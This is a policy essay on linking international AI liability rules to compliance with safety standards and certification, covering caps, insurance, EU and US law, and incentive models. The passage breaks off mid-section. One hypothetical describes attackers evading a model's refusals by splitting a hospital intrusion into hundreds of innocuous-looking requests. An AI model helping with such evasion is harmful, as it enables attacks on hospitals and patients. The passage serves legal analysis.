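# Linking international AI liability to compliance with international safety standards

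## Liability, safety standards and the ways to connect them

An international liability convention is a treaty that settles who pays, how much they pay and which courts decide when an activity in one country harms people in another. Governments have agreed such treaties for oil spills, air accidents and nuclear accidents, but none for artificial intelligence. An AI convention could make a developer's liability depend on whether it met an agreed safety standard. A developer that met the standard might owe less after an accident, or victims might find it harder to win a case against it. A developer that ignored the standard would face heavier claims. Safety rules normally govern what a company does before anything goes wrong, while liability law settles what it owes afterwards. A treaty could link the two in several ways, with different results for victims.

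A hypothetical case helps show the differences. Suppose a Canadian company develops a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Banks in Canada, Brazil and Indonesia let the model handle payments. An error in the model sends money to the wrong accounts, causing losses of $1 billion in Canada, $2 billion in Brazil and $3 billion in Indonesia. The developer's assets and insurance total $4 billion. The legal rules in this example do not describe the actual law of the three countries.

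### Who pays, and how much

Fault-based liability covers only harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. A motorist who drives carefully and skids on invisible ice owes nothing under such a rule. The banks' customers would therefore have to show that the developer failed to take such care, for example by skipping a test that its rivals ran. That is hard to show because the developer holds the training logs and test records. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, a comparison of liability regimes, Tran (2026) of the London School of Economics argues that opaque systems and long chains of developers and users put claimants at a persistent disadvantage under fault rules.

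Under strict liability, the party that caused the harm pays without proof of fault, as the operator of a nuclear plant does for a radiation leak even if it ran the plant well. The customers would still have to prove that the model caused their losses, and the developer might argue that the banks set it up badly.

A liability cap is the most a liable party must pay for one event, whatever the damage. If a developer's liability were capped at $1.5 billion and losses came to $6 billion, victims who shared the money in proportion to their losses would each recover a quarter of what they lost. Many caps have an exception for very bad conduct, and if a victim proves such conduct, the liable party owes the full loss.

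Compulsory insurance addresses a different problem. Some parties are judgment-proof, meaning they have too few assets or too little insurance to pay for the harm they may cause, so their victims may go unpaid even if a court awards damages. The usual remedy is to require insurance for the risky activity. Most countries do this with motorists, and the United States did it with nuclear reactors in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. According to Tran, the act required operators to buy some $50–65 million of private cover and backed it with a federal guarantee.

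A compensation fund is a pool of money, usually raised from an industry, that pays victims what the liable party does not. Oil importers finance such funds for tanker spills.

These devices tend to be adopted together because each creates a need for another. Strict liability without insurance may produce awards that nobody can collect. Insurers want a limit on what they might have to pay, which is one reason for a cap. A cap leaves victims short unless a fund makes up the difference. The Paris Convention, a nuclear liability treaty of 1960, explicitly combines several layers of compensation. Tran gives the current minimums as €700 million from the operator's private insurance, €500 million from the state where the plant stands and €300 million from the member states together.

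### Three countries, three courts

Without a treaty, the victims in the payments case would probably sue in three places under three sets of rules. A Canadian court might require proof of fault while a Brazilian court applied strict liability. The Indonesian claimants might win at home but have to persuade a Canadian court to enforce the judgment because the developer kept no assets in Indonesia. Compensation would depend more on who collected first than on the merits of each claim. If the Canadian and Brazilian claimants collected first, they would recover their $3 billion in full, leaving the Indonesians $1 billion to cover losses of $3 billion.

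Tran's paper is about this kind of gap and begins with small cases. An Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI, an American company, after ChatGPT falsely linked the mayor to a foreign bribery scandal. The claim never went ahead, but a court would have had to decide which country's law applied to a statement generated in one country about a person in another. A harder example is a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open American model. If the chatbot gives bad advice, local law probably applies to the firm, but the responsibility of the company that trained the model is unsettled. The most extreme cases are catastrophes too large for any single state to compensate.

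Tran expects harms like these to become more frequent and more severe because products in many countries are built on the same base model, so a flaw in the model spreads to all of them. The argument is plausible, but it is based on the structure of the supply chain, and the paper gives no count of incidents.

Most of the paper is about precedents. COVAX, the programme that distributed Covid-19 vaccines to poorer countries, had a no-fault scheme that let people with serious side effects claim compensation without suing a manufacturer, including in places with weak courts. The International Monetary Fund is an example of states pooling resources when a crisis moves too fast for each to act alone. The paper analyses the nuclear conventions most closely. They channel liability, meaning they direct every claim to one party, the operator of the reactor. They also generally concentrate the cases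 in the courts of the country where the accident happened, so victims know whom to sue and where.

Each precedent fits AI poorly in some respect. Governments backed vaccines with public money because they wanted people to take them. AI is mainly a commercial business, so a state guarantee could let companies keep the profits while taxpayers cover the losses. Channelling liability to the operator works for reactors because the operator is large, easy to identify and in control of the site. In AI the nearest equivalent may be a start-up that adapted someone else's model, and it may have almost no money to pay claims. Tran calls choosing the right party in such a fragmented industry "arguably bordering on the practically infeasible".

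Limited membership could also leave some losses uncovered. Until the late 1980s, the Paris Convention and its United Nations counterpart, the Vienna Convention, operated separately, so people in a Vienna state did not automatically receive compensation for damage from an accident in a Paris state. If Canada and Brazil joined an AI convention but Indonesia did not, half the losses in the payments case could fall outside it.

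Tran presents strict liability, pooled funds, channelling and shared international cover as possible elements of a liability regime, but declines to propose a specific institution because the political and economic barriers to a binding regime are, in Tran's view, too high, above all the rivalry between the United States and China. These elements determine who pays and from which funds. Whether a developer's safety record should affect the amount is a separate question, and discussing it requires some terms from safety regulation.

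### Standards, requirements, audits and certificates

A safety standard is a document that describes good practice. It might state that a developer should test a model for dangerous abilities before release, keep the results and have a way to shut the model down. A standard is not binding on its own, but it becomes a legal requirement when a law or treaty obliges people to follow it. The law or treaty can either write out the standard's content or name the document, and lawyers call the second method incorporation by reference.

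An audit examines whether a developer does what the standard describes. It produces a report, which may contain many reservations. In certification, an authorised body goes further and finds that a developer or a model meets a stated standard. A certificate for a developer covers its procedures, and a certificate for a model covers one product.

A liability treaty needs to distinguish complying with a standard from being certified, though people often use the words interchangeably. The Canadian developer could have followed the whole standard without ever applying for a certificate. It could also hold a valid certificate from March for a model that it updated in June, with the update introducing the payment error. If the treaty protects developers that complied in fact, courts in Ottawa, Brasília and Jakarta may each hold their own inquiry and reach different answers about the same model.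 If it protects developers that hold a certificate, all three courts can rely on the same document, which is quicker and more uniform, but victims bear the cost when the certifier makes a mistake.

### Reward, penalty and evidence

A treaty can reward compliance through a safe harbour, a rule that protects a party from some or all liability if it meets stated conditions. Complete protection would be immunity, and the developer in the payments case would pay nothing. Partial protection could be the $1.5 billion cap. If the ordinary rule is strict liability without a cap, an uncertified developer would pay everything it has, $4 billion, and leave $2 billion of the losses unpaid. A certified developer would pay $1.5 billion and leave $4.5 billion unpaid. Certification would therefore save the developer $2.5 billion, and the victims would lose that amount unless a compensation fund replaced it.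 Supporters would reply that this comparison takes the accident as given, and that it might never have happened if the prospect of a cap had led the developer to test the model properly.

Alternatively, the treaty can penalise developers without a certificate by holding them strictly liable with no cap, while certified developers stay under ordinary fault-based liability. Victims of certified developers are then no worse off than under a plain fault rule, and victims of uncertified developers no longer have to prove carelessness. The burden falls on developers outside the scheme, including small ones that took care but could not afford certification. The penalty also has little effect on a judgment-proof company, because a developer that owns $10 million faces the same loss under unlimited liability as under a $10 million cap.

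Rewarding certified developers with lower liability and penalizing uncertified ones with higher liability can produce the same gap between the two groups, so the approaches are easily confused. They differ in which group remains under the ordinary liability rule. Lowering liability below that rule comes at the expense of victims, while raising it above the rule comes at the expense of developers. A draft treaty that refers only to "differentiated liability" does not specify which of them would pay for the incentive.

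The third possibility is to leave the sums unchanged and treat compliance as evidence. A developer would raise a compliance defence, arguing that meeting the applicable safety rules should defeat or weaken a claim, and the court would consider the certificate when deciding whether the developer took reasonable care. The certificate could be anything from one fact among many to grounds for a rebuttable presumption, a conclusion the court must draw unless the other side proves otherwise. Failure to meet a standard may also suggest carelessness and so count against the developer.

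This link matters only where liability depends on how careful the developer was. Under strict liability it does not, so proof of care is irrelevant, except perhaps in a dispute over breaking the cap. A treaty that combined strict liability with a compliance defence would have to specify what the defence was for. The links can also be combined. For example, a treaty might cap the liability of certified developers and let victims break the cap by proving a deliberate breach of the standard.

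### What exists in December 2026

No international body certifies AI models, and no convention fixes liability for the harm they cause. The nearest thing to a general AI treaty is the framework convention that the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened for signature in September 2024. It contains articles on remedies and on risk management, but Stoyanova (2025) explains in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that it is a human rights treaty and "not a product safety regime". As a framework convention, it sets out broad principles that each state carries out in its own way. It binds states and reaches companies only indirectly, so it would not give an Indonesian bank customer a claim against a Canadian developer.

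The convention also does not appear to be in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the European Union's ratification in May. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, whose latest entry dates from June 2026, lists 21 signatories and no other ratification. The Union is not a member state of the Council, so its ratification does not count towards the three.

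Technical capacity sits mostly with national bodies. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, list AI safety institutes or similar bodies in the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. These institutes test models and study how to test them better. They do not issue certificates with legal effect abroad, and the British institute said in 2024 that evaluations could not yet be used for certification. Scholefield and colleagues also report that researchers want agreements between states because the supply chain for AI hardware is global, harm crosses borders, and competition may lead states to neglect safety. The last reason bears on liability, because a government that imposes a costly standard alone may fear losing developers to countries without one. A treaty that attached the same legal consequences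 everywhere would ease that fear.

In November 2026 two political initiatives came closer to linking liability with safety standards. On 9 November governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The version in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits the signatories to "rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities", with independent evaluation by third parties. It states that incentives can encourage developers to put safety first, and recognises that legal frameworks should clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, including across borders, partly to give AI companies legal certainty.

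The Call contains a standard, an incentive and a reference to cross-border liability in one section, but it does not connect them. It leaves the standards to national authorities, so each country could set a different one. It sets no deadline, and CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that it lacks teeth, according to Stanciuc (2026), *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, on the technology site The Next Web. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six governments and ten companies and said the text remained open to others. The Dutch government's list has nine companies and nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta, and a liability treaty without them would miss many of the developers it was meant for.

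Two weeks later, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risk within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight. Liability was not on that list. The next day, at the Security Council, Guterres said that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had earned public trust "because we acted to hold their makers to account", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

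Nuclear energy is an awkward example for that argument. Under the conventions Tran describes, every claim goes to the company that runs the reactor, and the company that built it normally owes the victims nothing. An AI treaty that copied these conventions exactly might make the banks that ran the model pay the whole $6 billion and the developer pay nothing.

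## What a certificate proves in court

When a treaty treats compliance as evidence, its drafters must decide how far a certificate binds the judge. They can make it conclusive, so that the claim fails once the developer produces a valid certificate. They can instead let the judge weigh it with the other evidence and perhaps give it little weight. A middle option is a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer took reasonable care.

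Breaking a standard can count against the developer in the same range of ways. A judge may treat the breach as one sign of carelessness, presume carelessness unless the developer disproves it, or treat it as carelessness without further argument. A treaty does not have to give compliance and breach equal weight, and neither American nor European law does.

### The hospital lawsuit

Suppose a criminal group uses a certified model to break into a hospital network's computers. The network cancels operations for two weeks and rebuilds its systems, at a cost of $40 million. The attackers disappear, so the network sues the developer. The safety standard required the developer to test whether the model refuses requests for help with an attack, and the developer did so. The attackers evaded the refusals by splitting the job into several hundred requests, each of which looked like routine maintenance.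 A monitor that reads all of an account's requests together would have caught the attackers and would have cost $300,000 a year, but the standard did not require one.

This example uses invented facts and the ordinary rule of fault-based liability. It also assumes that the developer owes a duty of care to a stranger whom its customer attacks, and that the customer's crime does not relieve the developer of responsibility. A real developer would contest both assumptions.

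If the certificate is conclusive, the network loses and bears the whole $40 million. The monitor is irrelevant because the court never considers whether the developer was careful. The network's lawyers could only challenge the certificate itself, for example by showing that it covered an earlier version of the model or that the developer had hidden test results from the certifier. Supporters of this rule can point out that experts examined the model before release, whereas a judge looking back after an attack may find every missing precaution obvious. That advantage is greatest for dangers the experts considered, but here the standard covered single requests and left out the attackers' method.

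If the certificate is only evidence, the network must prove that the developer was probably careless and that the carelessness caused the loss. The developer can use the certificate to show that it tested seriously, but the network can point out that the monitor was cheap compared with the harm. The network would probably win unless the developer had a good reason for leaving the monitor out, such as false alarms that locked thousands of honest customers out of their accounts.

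Under a presumption, the result depends on what evidence the network may use to rebut it. If the network must show that the developer departed from the standard, it loses, because the developer followed it. If any evidence of carelessness will do, the monitor is probably enough for the network to win.

The more generous kind of presumption, which tells the court to presume care until the claimant disproves it, mostly restates the ordinary rule under fault-based liability, where the claimant already has to prove carelessness. Similarly, a 2009 aviation treaty presumes that an airline with a system for meeting security rules was not reckless, even though victims who seek additional compensation from the airline must prove intent or recklessness anyway. The presumption makes a difference if an AI liability treaty also demands stronger proof. If a judge thinks it 65 per cent likely that the developer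 was careless, that meets the usual civil test of "more likely than not", but it would probably fail the stricter test of "clear and convincing" evidence, which American courts use for some questions. The presumption also matters where the law otherwise makes defendants prove their own care, because the certificate then returns the burden to the victim.

Now suppose that the developer never applied for a certificate and also left out the monitor. If the treaty gives the missing certificate no legal effect, the network wins in the ordinary way, by proving that a careful developer would have installed the monitor. If the treaty presumes carelessness, the developer has to prove that it took care, which the evidence about the monitor makes difficult. If uncertified developers are strictly liable, the network needs to prove only that the model caused its loss.

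The harshest rule within fault-based liability is negligence per se, which treats breaking a safety law as negligence in itself. The *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), a summary of American law that judges often follow, limits the rule to laws "designed to protect against the type of accident the actor's conduct causes" and to victims whom the law was meant to protect. It also excuses some violations. A developer that had waited eight months for certification might argue that it had taken reasonable care to comply. Another might argue that complying would have been more dangerous, for instance because the standard required it to publish test results that would have helped attackers.

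Negligence per se establishes that the developer failed to take due care, but the network still has to prove that the breach caused its loss. Here the breach did not cause the loss. The standard did not require the monitor, so the attackers would have succeeded even if the developer had met the standard in full. The network therefore has to argue that leaving out the monitor was careless in itself, which is the argument it would have made against a certified developer. A rule against non-compliant developers helps victims most when the standard required the missing precaution, for example when a developer skips the refusal tests and attackers simply ask for help.

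### American law treats regulation as a minimum

Although federal approval blocks many lawsuits over medical devices, ordinary American product law treats compliance with safety rules only as evidence. The main statement of this principle is section 4 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, published in 1998. Under section 4, a product that violates an applicable safety statute or regulation is defective with respect to the risks that the statute or regulation was meant to reduce. If the product complies, the court may take that into account but can still find the product defective.

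The difference arises because courts regard safety rules as minimum requirements. A company that breaks a rule has skipped a precaution the authorities had already identified, but obeying every rule doesn't rule out that it ignored a danger they had not considered or that appeared after they wrote the rules.

The hospital network would have a good case under section 4 if the court accepted that a model is a product. To prove a defective design, it would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, and the same model with a monitor is such a design. The developer would point to a comment in the Restatement that lets a court treat compliance as decisive in some cases. The rule must be recent, address the issue in dispute, and come from a thorough, fair and expert process. A standard that did not mention monitoring across requests would fail the second condition.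 The developer would have a much stronger case if the standard's drafters had studied such monitors and decided not to require them. Misleading the certifier would greatly weaken its case, because the comment gives compliance little or no weight when a company has supplied false information or withheld information the authority needed.

Section 4 covers statutes and regulations, so it would not apply to a certificate under a voluntary standard. A treaty standard would count only after national law had made it binding.

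Two American texts would apply this approach to AI. The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a Senate bill from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, repeats section 4 almost word for word for claims about careless design and inadequate warnings. It also allows a strict liability claim over AI products in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition, including when someone misuses them in a foreseeable way. The clauses on compliance do not mention that claim. The bill counts financial injury as harm, which would cover much of the network's loss. But it gives the right to sue to attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals, so it is unclear whether the network could sue in its own name.

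Under the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill that the non-profit Future of Life Institute offers to American states, compliance with a regulation, a voluntary standard or industry practice "does not by itself defeat liability". A certificate could still influence the court, since the bill directs judges to consider how rigorous and independent a developer's testing was.

### The European product liability directive

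*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive, which still governs earlier products. The new definition of a product includes software. The European Commission's *Commission Services analysis of the links between the proposal for AI Liability* (2024) concludes that the maker of a general-purpose model is liable like any other manufacturer, even when another company has built the model into its own product. Claimants must prove a defect, their damage and the causal link between the two, but they do not have to prove fault.

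The hospital network would lose immediately because only natural persons can claim under the directive. The Commission's staff give the example of a cleaning robot. If it injures a child in a pushchair, the parents can use the directive, but if it damages a police car, the police cannot. The directive also excludes data used for professional purposes and property used only for such purposes.

However, a patient left with a permanent injury by the cancelled operations could sue. If the model was certified, the court would treat the certificate as evidence. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires, and the judge considers product safety requirements along with all the other circumstances.

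The directive has a narrow compliance defence. Under Article 11(1)(d), a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the defect "is due to compliance of the product with legal requirements". The recitals, which explain the articles, limit this to cases where compliance was "precisely the reason" for the defect (Council of the EU, 2024). The developer could not use this defence, because the standard left it free to install the monitor. The defence might succeed if a binding privacy law had forbidden the developer to read a customer's requests together.

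If the model did not comply, the patient could rely on Article 10(2)(b), which requires the court to presume a defect when the claimant shows that the product breaks mandatory safety requirements intended to protect against the risk of the damage suffered. The lack of a voluntary certificate would not trigger this presumption. Once the defect is established, Article 10(3) adds a presumption of causation if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. The developer may rebut both presumptions. Under section 4 of the American Restatement, by contrast, breaking such a requirement makes the product defective outright.

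It is unclear whether a model that helps an attacker counts as "defective" when the attacker's victims sue. Article 13 prevents courts from reducing a manufacturer's liability because a third party contributed to the damage, and the recitals give the example of someone exploiting a security flaw in the product. That example fits the hospital's own software better than the model, but the patient would argue that the attackers also exploited a flaw in the model by getting around its refusals.

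The directive would also make it harder for a treaty to reward certified developers with a liability cap. Article 15 forbids national laws that limit a manufacturer's liability to an injured person, and the recitals name financial ceilings as an example. A member state therefore could not introduce the cap on its own for claims under the directive. The Union would have to make an exception, as Article 2 already does for nuclear accidents covered by international conventions.

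### A presumption that concerns regulators

The presumption of conformity in the EU AI Act helps a developer satisfy the authorities that enforce the Act, but it does not bar a victim's claim. Under *Article 40*, a high-risk AI system or general-purpose model that follows harmonised standards is presumed to meet the Act's requirements, to the extent that the standards cover them. Harmonised standards are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. *Recital 9* confirms that existing rights to compensation "remain unaffected and fully applicable".

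Ahern (2025) explains in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* that the Act relies on voluntary standards and conformity assessments rather than requiring a public authority to evaluate and authorise each high-risk system. After the assessment, the provider declares that the system conforms and attaches the CE marking. A judge who treated that marking as proof of safety would give it more authority than this process supports.

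The presumption could still affect a lawsuit indirectly. A patient who wants to use Article 10(2)(b) of the product liability directive must show that the developer broke a mandatory requirement, which is harder if the developer followed every relevant standard. The patient could still argue that the missing monitor broke a requirement, because the presumption covers only what the standards cover.

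### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, might have helped the hospital network more. It would have covered companies as well as individuals and left each country's rules on fault in place. It would also have made causation easier to prove, since an outsider can rarely show how a developer's mistake led to a particular output.

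Under Article 4, the court would have presumed a causal link between the defendant's fault and the AI system's output if three conditions were met. The claimant had to establish a breach of a duty meant to prevent that kind of damage. It had to be reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the output. The claimant also had to prove that the output led to the damage. The defendant could rebut the presumption.

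For providers of high-risk systems, only a breach of listed AI Act requirements, such as those on data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, could have triggered the presumption. Meeting them all would have protected a provider from it, but would not have proved that the provider had been careful or defeated the claim. Paperwork failures would not have triggered the presumption either. The recitals give the example of a provider that fails to file documents with the authorities and is then sued for physical injury. A developer whose only failing was a missing certificate would probably have been treated the same way.

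In February 2025 the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, as Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) recounts. The formal notice, the European Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025), followed in October. A company harmed by an AI model in the EU therefore still depends mainly on the fault and evidence rules of the country whose law applies.

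### Rebutting a presumption without the evidence

The hospital example assumed that the network could prove what the monitor would have done, which would be difficult in practice. The network could learn from public sources that such monitors exist and what they cost. But it would struggle to show that the attackers had used this model, that the monitor would have flagged their accounts, or that an engineer had asked for one and a manager had refused. The developer holds the records that would settle these points. One of the findings in the Future of Life Institute's bill is that developers have "functionally exclusive access" to design choices, training data and test results. If victims could rebut a presumption only with documents they cannot obtain, the presumption would in many cases be effectively conclusive.

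A treaty could respond by requiring disclosure, as the European Union's product liability directive does. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can obtain a court order for relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets by redacting documents or restricting access to hearings. According to the recitals, the developer may have to compile new documents from its records. If it refuses to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective.

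That penalty would suit a treaty because a court can impose it on a foreign company. A court in Jakarta, for example, cannot search an office in Toronto, but it can presume a defect if the Toronto company ignores its order. The claimant might still need a Canadian court to enforce the judgment.

A claimant may still be unable to explain a complex model after disclosure. Article 10(4) therefore requires the court to presume a defect or a causal link if proof would be excessively difficult despite disclosure and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The recitals mention machine learning as a possible source of such difficulty, and the claimant does not have to explain how the system works to rely on that difficulty.

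European courts were already willing to accept indirect proof. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* describes a 2015 ruling that pacemakers from a group with an unusually high failure rate could count as defective without proof that a particular patient's device was faulty. The same reasoning could help people harmed by AI, because many customers use identical copies of a model. If attackers had used the same trick against three other hospitals, the hospital network could rely on those attacks as evidence too.

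Disclosure has limits, because a claimant must first know enough to make a plausible claim, and the network may not even know which model the attackers used. A developer also cannot hand over results from a test it never ran or a log it deleted. The Future of Life Institute's bill would require developers to keep safety records for at least six years after release, and would let courts draw conclusions against a developer that could not produce them. Under the European directive, courts presume a product is defective if its developer failed to build in logging that the law requires. Without such rules, a disclosure duty could reward developers for keeping fewer records.

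Certification could make some of this easier, since the certifier will already have seen the developer's test results. A treaty could grant the presumption only to developers that deposited their records with the certifier, and let claimants apply to a court for access. But those records would mostly cover the topics in the standard, which in the hospital case did not include monitors. An email in which a manager rejected a monitor would still be on the developer's servers, so the network would need a disclosure order to get it.

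## How a liability reward changes a developer's choices

The developer in the hospital case decided not to pay for the monitor long before anyone sued, and economists who study accident law are mostly interested in that earlier decision. They treat damages as a price on causing harm, so a company that expects to pay them has a reason to spend money on prevention. A treaty that reduces damages for certified developers will lead some of them to spend more on safety and others to spend less, depending largely on how much each could pay after a worst-case accident.

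### Why dangerous industries face both lawsuits and safety rules

American drug makers must test a medicine before the regulator licenses it, and patients can still sue them afterwards. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell (1984) explained that this overlap is usually worthwhile, because each tool makes up for a weakness in the other. Regulators know less than companies do about the risk each company creates, so a single standard is too strict for low-risk companies and too lax for high-risk ones. Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which knows its own risks, but it deters less if some victims never sue or if the company could not pay them in full.

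An earlier version, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983), gives an example in which each company in a group could cause an accident costing between $10,000 and $100,000. If regulators act alone, the best single standard makes each company spend $86.12 on care. If victims can also sue, each company has $80,000 in assets, and the chance of a lawsuit after an accident is 90 per cent, the best standard falls to $70, because fear of damages already leads most companies to spend more than that. If each company has only $60,000 and the chance of a lawsuit is 50 per cent, liability is too weak to help, and the best standard returns to $86.12.

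The standard can be as low as $70 only because companies that merely meet it still fear lawsuits. If compliance brought immunity, they would have no financial reason to do more than the standard requires.

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, recommend a low standard for a different reason, which is that a company cannot be sure what a court will later call reasonable care. They consider fault-based liability and leave aside the problems of victims who don't sue and companies that can't pay. If the uncertainty is slight, the company takes more care than it should, because a little extra care greatly reduces the risk of losing a case. If the uncertainty is large, the company takes too little care, because extra care barely changes that risk. The proofs are in a working paper of the same title, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), which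 gives genetic engineering as an example of a new technology where this uncertainty arises. Frontier AI is probably in a similar position today. If so, a minimum standard would help, and the best minimum is again below the ideal level of care because liability stays in force.

Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, found weaknesses in both models. In the model of Kolstad and colleagues, regulators could order the ideal level of care, which would make liability unnecessary. Shavell's result depends on courts repeatedly failing to increase awards to make up for the victims who never sue. If courts did so, and all companies were equally wealthy, one tool alone would always do as well as both. Schmitz showed that using both tools can still be best, even without court errors, when some companies are rich and others poor, with the standard controlling the poor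 companies and liability controlling the rich ones.

This version suits AI developers because their finances differ so much. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurance company, asked which developers could survive a $20 billion claim, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. In mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars and could have paid easily. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere had annual revenues of about $100 million or less, and such a claim would plausibly have bankrupted them. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge because it was unclear whether investors would have rescued them. Those figures are old for an industry growing this fast, but wide differences in wealth are likely to last.

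### Three developers and one accident

Suppose a frontier model could cause an accident that costs $10 billion. Its developer can take no precautions, meet an agreed standard, or take more care than the standard requires. The expected harm is $10 billion multiplied by the chance of the accident.

| Level of care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
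| None | $0 | 2% | $200 million | $200 million |
| Standard | $50 million | 1% | $100 million | $150 million |
| Extra care | $90 million | 0.5% | $50 million | $140 million |

Extra care is best for society. Under strict liability, a large developer that could pay the full $10 billion faces the costs in the last column, so it takes extra care.

A medium-sized developer that could pay only $4 billion would instead do nothing. This gives it a 2 per cent chance of losing $4 billion, an expected loss of $80 million. Meeting the standard would cost it $90 million, made up of $50 million for the precautions and $40 million in expected damages, and extra care would cost $110 million. A small developer that could pay $2 billion would also do nothing, since its expected loss is only $40 million. Both could be held liable for $10 billion, but they know they will never pay most of it. With these figures,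 a developer must be able to pay more than $5 billion before meeting the standard is its cheapest option, and more than $8 billion before extra care is.

If the treaty gives certified developers full immunity and keeps strict liability for the rest, the large developer can meet the standard for $50 million and owe nothing. It therefore cuts the other $40 million it was spending on extra care, and the cost to society rises from $140 million to $150 million. The medium developer gets certified, because the certificate costs $50 million and doing nothing would cost it $80 million. This lowers the cost to society from $200 million to $150 million. The small developer still does nothing, because the certificate costs $50 million and it has only $40 million at stake.

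With one developer of each size, immunity saves society $40 million overall. It would cost society more than it saves in an industry with more than five large developers for every medium one.

The effect on victims is also mixed. People harmed by the large developer lose the right to $10 billion. People at risk from the medium developer are slightly better off before any accident, because their expected unpaid loss falls from $120 million to $100 million. But if the accident happens, they get nothing instead of sharing $4 billion.

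A government that has the power to make certification compulsory can do better than a reward by using that power and leaving strict liability in place. The large developer then takes extra care because it fears the damages, and the other two meet the standard because they have to. Schmitz recommends this combination. A reward makes more sense where governments cannot compel certification, for instance when a developer can move to a country that doesn't require it.

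### Caps and compulsory insurance

A treaty could offer a smaller reward, such as the $1.5 billion cap from the payments example. The medium developer would still get certified, because that would cost it $65 million, compared with $80 million for doing nothing. The large developer would still drop to the standard, and the small one would do nothing. All three would take the same care as under immunity, but victims of certified developers would receive $1.5 billion.

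The large developer takes extra care only if the cap is above $8 billion, while the medium developer gets certified only if it is below $3 billion, so no single cap achieves both. At $5 billion, for example, the large developer does only what the standard requires and the medium one does nothing.

One response is to reduce liability by degrees. The conference paper *Legal Liability for Unavoidable AI Harm Should Depend on Explainability* (2025) proposes that developers owe less the better they score on agreed explainability benchmarks. In the example, the treaty could cap liability for developers that meet the standard and give immunity only to those that take extra care. The large developer would then take extra care if the cap was above $4 billion, which is closer to the medium developer's $3 billion limit but still above it. Certifiers would also have to measure extra care reliably. Another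 response is a cap that rises with the developer's wealth, but this would tempt rich companies to put their riskiest models into subsidiaries with few assets.

Compulsory insurance changes developers' choices more. Suppose every developer must insure against the full $10 billion, and insurers charge exactly the expected damages. A developer pays a premium of $200 million if it does nothing, $100 million if it meets the standard, and $50 million if it takes extra care. Even the small developer now bears the whole cost of its risk, and all three developers take extra care.

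That result requires insurers to see how careful each developer is. If they can see only the certificate, every certified developer pays $100 million. Extra care then costs $40 million and saves nothing, so all three developers do only what the standard requires. If insurers charge everyone the same, they create what economists call moral hazard, where no developer has a reason to take any care, not even the large one that would have been careful without insurance.

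| Rule | Large developer | Medium developer | Small developer | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | Extra care | None | None | $540 million |
| Immunity if certified | Standard | Standard | None | $500 million |
| $1.5 billion cap if certified | Standard | Standard | None | $500 million |
| Compulsory certification and strict liability | Extra care | Standard | Standard | $440 million |
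| Strict liability, insurance priced on the certificate | Standard | Standard | Standard | $450 million |
| Strict liability, insurance priced on actual care | Extra care | Extra care | Extra care | $420 million |

Immunity and compulsory insurance work badly together because insurers would owe nothing for a certified developer and so would have no reason to check on it. Weil and Arnold (2025), in their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue more generally that insurance stops tracking risk if companies do not expect to owe anything.

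Developers may also be unable to buy this much cover. Insurers told Trout that they might offer frontier developers a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, at 6 to 10 per cent of the insured sum per year. Trout expects the market for cover much above $500 million to fail unless governments step in. The proposed remedy would require the few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion each, forbid them to use in-house insurers, and press them to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. In the example, $2 billion of accurately priced cover would bring the medium developer up to the standard. The small developer would have $4 billion at stake, counting its own assets, but would still do nothing.

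### What changes when many countries join

A developer's choice also depends on its rivals, because safety tests take time that a rival can use to win customers. Suppose two large developers are racing to release a model. If only one skips the tests, it takes $120 million in profit from the other.

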